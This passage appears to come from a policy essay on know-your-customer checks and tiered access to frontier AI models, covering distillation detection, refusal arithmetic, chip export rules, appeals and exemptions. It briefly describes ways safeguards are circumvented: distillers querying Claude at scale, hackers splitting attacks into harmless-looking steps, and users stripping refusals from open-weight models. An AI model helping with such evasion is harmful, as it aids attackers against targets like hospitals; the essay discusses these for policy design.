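Shared payment methods helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts. A careful state agency would not reuse payment methods, and a stolen card leads investigators to the victim of the theft. Payment records are therefore more useful for linking accounts that a seller already suspects than for finding the first one.

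Usage patterns are the strongest evidence of distillation because it needs an enormous number of similar requests. An NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one person would. Both are suspicious even if the customer has a valid passport. MiniMax revealed itself by moving nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

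Quiet misuse is much harder to find. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. If the only fraudulent accounts were 100 run by a spy agency, the same software would flag 90 of them and 9,999 honest ones, so 99 percent of the flagged accounts would be honest. Staff would need other evidence, such as the content of the requests, to find the spies.

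The advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. At these error rates, some honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why. A customer whose account is closed by mistake at least knows it and can complain.

Sellers can detect more when they share information. Anthropic says that other companies had seen the same people and behavior on their platforms, which in some cases helped it identify the distillers. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025, 17 months before the public blacklisting. Nvidia's "no sell" list bound only Nvidia, so another supplier that didn't know about the inquiry could have kept selling. For American banks, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act addresses this problem by protecting them from lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other under its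 rules.

Sharing information about suspicious customers can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly identified a software firm in Jakarta as a front and passed its details to OpenAI and Google, they might close the firm's accounts the same week. The firm would then have to clear its name with three companies, and might never learn which of them had made the error.

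## How could access be tiered without shutting out whole populations?

A seller that cannot trust a country's official documents can refuse all of that country's residents, as some banks did. Banking is only a partial guide to the harm this would do, because people an AI company turns away usually have alternatives.

### What a refused customer can do instead

A foreign bank that loses its dollar accounts has few alternatives, since most dollar payments between countries pass through New York. But if Anthropic or OpenAI refuses a customer, that customer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without anyone's permission.

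Open-weight substitutes are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026 on its *Open-weight models* page. The best open-weight model on its test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by 4 months on average since January, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth.

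The substitute is also cheap. For its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute ran models through a simulated attack on a company network in mid-2026. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The institute found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

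A refusal therefore harms an honest hospital less than losing a bank account would, but it also does less to stop an attacker. It mainly delays attackers, and AISI thinks defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The delay can be short. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

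Anthropic can read a suspicious request and close the account that sent it. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can do neither, and users can remove the model's refusals.

Unlike open models, chips cannot be downloaded. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so a refused user may have to rent it from someone. A company that cannot rent advanced chips is much closer to a bank without access to dollars.

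### Nobody supervises the checks

Banks answer to national supervisors, and FATF tells those supervisors what to look for. AI companies have no equivalent of either. A company in San Francisco cannot look up how well a reseller in Jakarta checks its users, and no examiner will tell the company if it turns away too many honest Indonesians.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the newest international agreement on AI safety, does not fill this gap. President Macron hosted its signing on November 9, 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, with others still able to join. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published a day later, lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese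 company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the strongest models, published test results, protected channels for whistleblowers and faster warnings about serious incidents. They do not mention checking customers. The faster warnings could help, since the promise covers alerts between AI companies as well as between governments. But the signatories do not commit to a permanent mechanism, only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

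### What sellers have to fear

Fear of fines led banks to refuse more customers than the rules required. AI companies face less of this pressure because American law does not generally require them to identify their users, so they are not fined for failing to spot an impostor. The main exception is sanctions law, which is as strict for AI companies as for banks.

Companies that rent out chips have more to lose. Under the November chip rule, an operator in Malaysia that keeps serving a large Chinese customer without a license may be unable to buy more chips, and would then soon lose its other customers. For a large operator, losing its supply of chips would be much worse than the civil fine for breaking American export rules, which in 2025 was at most about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The easiest way to avoid losing that supply is to refuse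 every Chinese customer.

Model developers worry instead about another letter like the one that shut down Fable and Mythos in June. They have no published rule for avoiding one, so they may refuse more people to please officials. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics into national security.

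The governments that signed the Paris Call recognize a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Those laws may eventually bring fines. If they punish every failure without protecting careful sellers, AI companies will have the same reason as banks to refuse customers.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Take a country where an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, 1,000 of whom are abusers. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever abusers are rare. A check that catches 60 percent of abusers and wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest people turns away

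0.60 × 1,000 = 600 abusers

0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 honest people

The check might catch only 10 percent of the abusers if the government gives them good papers. It would then refuse 100 abusers and the same 49,950 honest people, because the government's help doesn't fix honest people's blurry photographs.

The company could instead check only people who want a dangerous capability, such as writing code that exploits software flaws. If 20,000 people apply and 200 of them are abusers, the check that catches 60 percent of abusers would block 120 of them, along with 990 honest applicants.

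| Rule | Abusers refused | Honest people refused | Honest people refused per abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all customers | 600 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 83 |
| Check all customers, abusers have state papers | 100 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 500 |
| Check applicants for a dangerous capability | 120 of 200 | 990 | 8 |
| Check those applicants, abusers have state papers | 20 of 200 | 990 | 50 |
| Refuse the whole country | 1,000 of 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |

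Checking only the applicants works better because 1 in 100 of them is an abuser, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all customers. This leaves 800 abusers among the ordinary customers. Those abusers cannot use the dangerous capability, but they can still write scam messages, so the company has to catch them by watching what they do.

The ban would stop fewer abusers than the last row shows, because an abuser with a government's help can register a company in another country and apply from there, which a schoolteacher can't do. If half of the abusers did this, the ban would stop 500 of them and still refuse all 999,000 honest people.

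### Sort by capability before country

Several proposals would reserve identity checks for the strongest systems and leave the rest open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logs and a way to withdraw access only in its top tier, which covers the most capable systems. Egan and Heim also favor a high threshold for rented computing power. They concede that it would miss some harmful models, but think a low one would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a range of checks, from simple registration to full KYC, and points out that a model can give a partial answer instead of refusing.

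It is hard to decide which requests to restrict, because people who want to repair a software flaw and people who want to attack it both start by asking a model to find it. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 also split their attacks into steps that looked harmless. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better AI than attackers, calls for more research on how to spot ambiguous requests as they arrive and release the answers only to authorized users. Biology has the same problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models should refuse, recommends withholding the most dangerous material from everyone except researchers testing the filters, and opening a second category to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. It warns that scientists could share their logins and that verifying someone's identity does not show what they intend.

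Open-weight models are also a reason to let restrictions expire. If they trail closed models by about six months, a capability that justified a passport check in April may be available to anyone by the end of the year. Sellers could review each restricted capability twice a year and drop the check when a free model does the job as well. They would need to be careful, because hosted models are easier to use than downloaded ones. AISI also warns that the past gap does not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

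### Let someone nearer do the checking

A reseller in the customer's country can read local papers and telephone the customer's employer. AI companies could accredit such firms, require them to label each user's traffic, and audit them. Audits need not be large. If 5 percent of a reseller's customers are fakes that an auditor would recognize, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one is

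1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

But auditors do not recognize false customers who have genuine papers, and a government can order a local reseller to admit its agents. Accreditation therefore suits countries with weak governments better than countries with complicit ones. Auditors could also send a reseller false applications, as the political scientists did to company-formation firms, to see whether it asks the right questions.

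The November chip rule exempts American companies from the license requirement for the five named countries if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Accreditation could replace the requirement that the company be American. A Malaysian operator that accepted American inspections and filed the same reports could get the same exemption. Because American courts could not easily punish it, the operator might also have to post a bond that it would forfeit if it lied.

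Small AI companies can't afford to investigate customers in 150 countries, and honest customers dislike proving who they are to each company. A shared service could check a customer once and give every member company the result. It would be most useful in poor countries with bad records, where it could collect other evidence, such as a letter from a university abroad. But its files would attract thieves. One wrong entry would also shut a customer out of every member company, so customers would need a right to see and correct their files. In a country whose government shelters misuse, the service would have to keep its staff and files elsewhere.

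In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, a commentary on the 2024 American proposal, Allison and Triolo (2024) suggest that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had reported, without passing the details to Washington. This would address the concerns of allies who fear American access to their companies' secrets. It would do little in a state that shelters misuse, because that state would receive the reports about its own agents.

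### Protect sellers who check properly

A safe harbor is a legal promise that a company that follows stated steps will not be punished if a customer deceives it. BIS asks data centers for "robust due diligence", and a safe harbor would define that phrase as a list of steps. Operators could then serve a Chinese-owned shop with 20 chips without worrying that an official would later call them careless.

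The danger is that sellers would do only what the list required. A front company with genuine papers would pass every step, and the seller would have no reason to look further. The protection should therefore lapse if the seller ignored evidence that something was wrong. Lawmakers could also make sellers publish how many applicants they refuse from each country, which AI companies already have in their records. When banks left Somalia, the US government had no such figures to show how much harm this did.

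### Name firms first, and say how to get off a list

Governments could act against a named company before they act against its country. The blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other firms affects those firms and their customers, whereas the license requirement for the five countries affects every local cloud company there. Measures against named companies can fail because a company can change its name, as Huione's payment business did, and they can ruin a firm before it has answered the charge. They should therefore extend to successor companies and give the accused firm a quick hearing. If the host government then licenses a successor, that is stronger evidence against the host government than the original offense.

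Some measures will still apply to whole countries, and those should have published criteria and a way for countries to get off the list. Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that other governments might be wary if Washington could order cloud companies to cut off customers without clearly explaining how it decided. The five countries on the chip list now have reason to be wary. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks that seemed never to have held the chips. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers. Both governments acted as Washington would want, but nobody has told them how much more they must do.

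AI companies' own lists have the same fault. *The Access List*, by okhodjaev, calls OpenAI's approach "default-deny". OpenAI could publish the reason for each exclusion, such as sanctions, and what would have to change to end it.

If some of the evidence is secret, officials could publish the standard and keep the evidence private. It would also help if listings lapsed after a year unless officials gave new written reasons. Forgotten suspicions would then not last for decades, and the criteria would be less likely to go out of date.

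### Appeals

If honest people fail a check at random, a second attempt clears most of those who failed. In the country with 1,000,000 customers, an honest person with a 5 percent chance of failing once has a 0.25 percent chance of failing twice, so the number of honest people refused falls from 49,950 to about 2,500. The number of abusers refused also falls, from 600 to 360, because they get a second attempt too.

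Errors are rarely random, though. Software that can't read a worn Ethiopian identity card will fail on the next try too. An appeal should therefore go to a person who can accept other evidence, which is affordable only if there are few appeals. If everyone refused under the general check appealed, and each case took half an hour, staff would need about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's work. Limiting checks to dangerous capabilities would make fair appeals possible, because staff would need only 555 hours for the 1,110 people refused.

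A company that explains every refusal also teaches abusers how to pass next time. It could instead tell applicants which category of evidence fell short, such as ownership or work history, without revealing what raised suspicion.

### Exemptions for aid and research

Sanctions law has faced a similar problem. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts money and goods for humanitarian aid from UN asset freezes. The US Treasury soon added matching general licenses, which let anyone who meets the conditions proceed without applying for individual permission. That September, it had already widened a license for Iran so that companies could offer ordinary Iranians more communications tools, including some cloud services.

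AI rules could copy this. A general license could let any hospital, school or aid agency use ordinary models, and relief workers use translation tools, even in a country under severe restrictions. Researchers who need more could apply with a sponsor abroad who would answer for them. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that binding rules on extreme risks will win broad support only if they come with promises of access, such as help with adapting open models and shared regional computing power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain by promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Voice and Access in AI* includes controlled access to existing models among the options for countries left out of frontier development.

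The exemption could be abused, because a military laboratory can call itself a university department and a government that directs hackers can also direct a hospital's IT staff. It should therefore cover ordinary use but not hacking or weapons-related biology. Companies may also refuse to serve exempt users, since an exemption permits a sale but does not require one. Banks often refused lawful humanitarian payments because checking them cost more than the banks earned from them. AI companies have less excuse, because their ordinary service costs little more to provide in Sudan than in Kenya, but governments may still have to pay for the checks.

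### Those who want more control, and those who want none

Some people think tiers are too weak. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified, check customers against global watchlists, and tie the system to licenses or a pause in AI development. This would make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but it would also give enormous power to whoever kept the watchlists, and a sheltering state would probably keep its agents off them. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects pressure for blunter limits on foreign access for other reasons, because thieves could steal a model's parameters from foreign data centers and foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation. Distillation is a reason to limit the volume of requests, however, and an honest user in Lagos sends too few to copy a model.

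Stricter rules on closed models also don't restrict open ones. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, replies that a system that has stopped one attack can then block millions of others. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos answers that attackers adapt faster than hospitals. Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese, so an American ban on open-weight releases would not bind them.

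Opponents' best argument for dropping customer checks is that the checks burden honest people and miss abusers who have a government's help. The figure of 500 honest people refused per abuser is some evidence for this. Opponents also fear that a government could demand records linking people's names to their private questions. Allison and Triolo recount a commercial objection from French experts, who warned in a report to President Macron that American checks on cloud customers could "reinforce American dominance".

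These arguments are good ones against checking every user of an ordinary chatbot, but they are weaker for a tool that can break into a power company. Professionals who use such a tool can reasonably expect to give their names, as locksmiths and pharmacists do. Without any checks, sellers could offer it only to everyone or to nobody, and after June 2026 most would probably choose nobody.

### One country at five degrees of involvement

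Orvania is an imaginary country of 30 million people. A gang there uses AI to break into foreign companies. Orvania's government may be unable to stop the gang, indifferent to it, profiting from it, protecting it or directing it.

| Orvania's government | Ordinary model use | Hacking and other dangerous capabilities | Large amounts of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | Open | Open to applicants with evidence from abroad | Open, with outside audits |
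| Indifferent | Open | Open to applicants with evidence from abroad | License and outside audits |
| Profiting | Open, but not through officials' companies | The same, with owners traced outside Orvania | Refuse firms tied to officials |
| Protecting | Open, with closer monitoring | Refuse, with narrow exemptions | Refuse, with narrow exemptions |
| Directing | Open if private citizens can get online | Refuse | Refuse |

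If Orvania is unable to act against misuse, the errors in its papers are honest mistakes. Sellers should not treat a missing record as suspicious, and should let a security engineer use a credit for reporting a software flaw or a reference from a foreign client instead. Donors could pay for a shared checking service.

An indifferent government doesn't bother to forge documents, so they still identify people. But the follow-up fails because the police won't visit the gang. Other governments should name the gang's companies and tell Orvania what would count as cooperation, such as answering requests within 60 days.

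When officials profit from misuse, their government's official documents also become less reliable, but mainly for people with connections. A minister's nephew can get a falsely clean registry entry, which a shopkeeper has no need of. Because the risk is concentrated in this small group, sellers should check foreign court files and property records for ties to officials. A local reseller owned by people with such ties should lose its accreditation, but its customers should be able to move to another reseller.

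When Orvania's government protects the gang, it will vouch for the gang and warn it about inquiries. Providers should then disregard official documents from Orvania when deciding who may use a model to write exploits. They should refuse Orvanian applicants this access unless a trusted body abroad, such as an incident-response team that has worked with them for years, can vouch for them.

If the government directs the hacking, it can also compel an honest engineer to hand over an approved account. A seller can decide whether to refuse everyone by comparing two numbers. Let H be the average extra harm that an abuser would do with the service, beyond what a downloaded model allows, and B the average extra benefit to an honest customer. Refusing everyone is better if

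H ÷ B > honest customers who would pass the check ÷ abusers who would pass it

Among the 20,000 applicants for the dangerous capability, the ordinary check lets through 18,810 honest people and 80 abusers, so a ban passes the test only if an abuser does more than 235 times as much harm as an honest customer gains. If the abusers have state papers, 180 get through and the threshold falls to about 105. One successful attack on a hospital network can cost millions of dollars, so a ban on that capability could pass. A ban on ordinary use by the 1,000,000 customers would fail, because the threshold is about 1,055 even when abusers have state papers, and an abuser can do nearly the same harm with a free model.

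The ratio also falls as the share of abusers rises. If half of the applicants worked for the government and had its papers, the ratio would be about 1. North Korea is close to this case even for ordinary use, because so few of its citizens can use the open internet without official permission that a ban would shut out almost no honest users. In China or Russia, millions of people would use a chatbot for homework or work email. There, the same reasoning supports keeping dangerous capabilities and large amounts of compute from companies under government control, but not keeping an ordinary chatbot from everyone who lives there.

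Even when a government directs the misuse, sellers should base refusals on where customers live and who controls them, not on their nationality. An Orvanian nurse in Toronto is no more useful to Orvania's hackers than her Canadian colleagues are, unless Orvania's government can threaten her family at home. A seller cannot detect such a threat from a passport, but it can limit what any one account may do.
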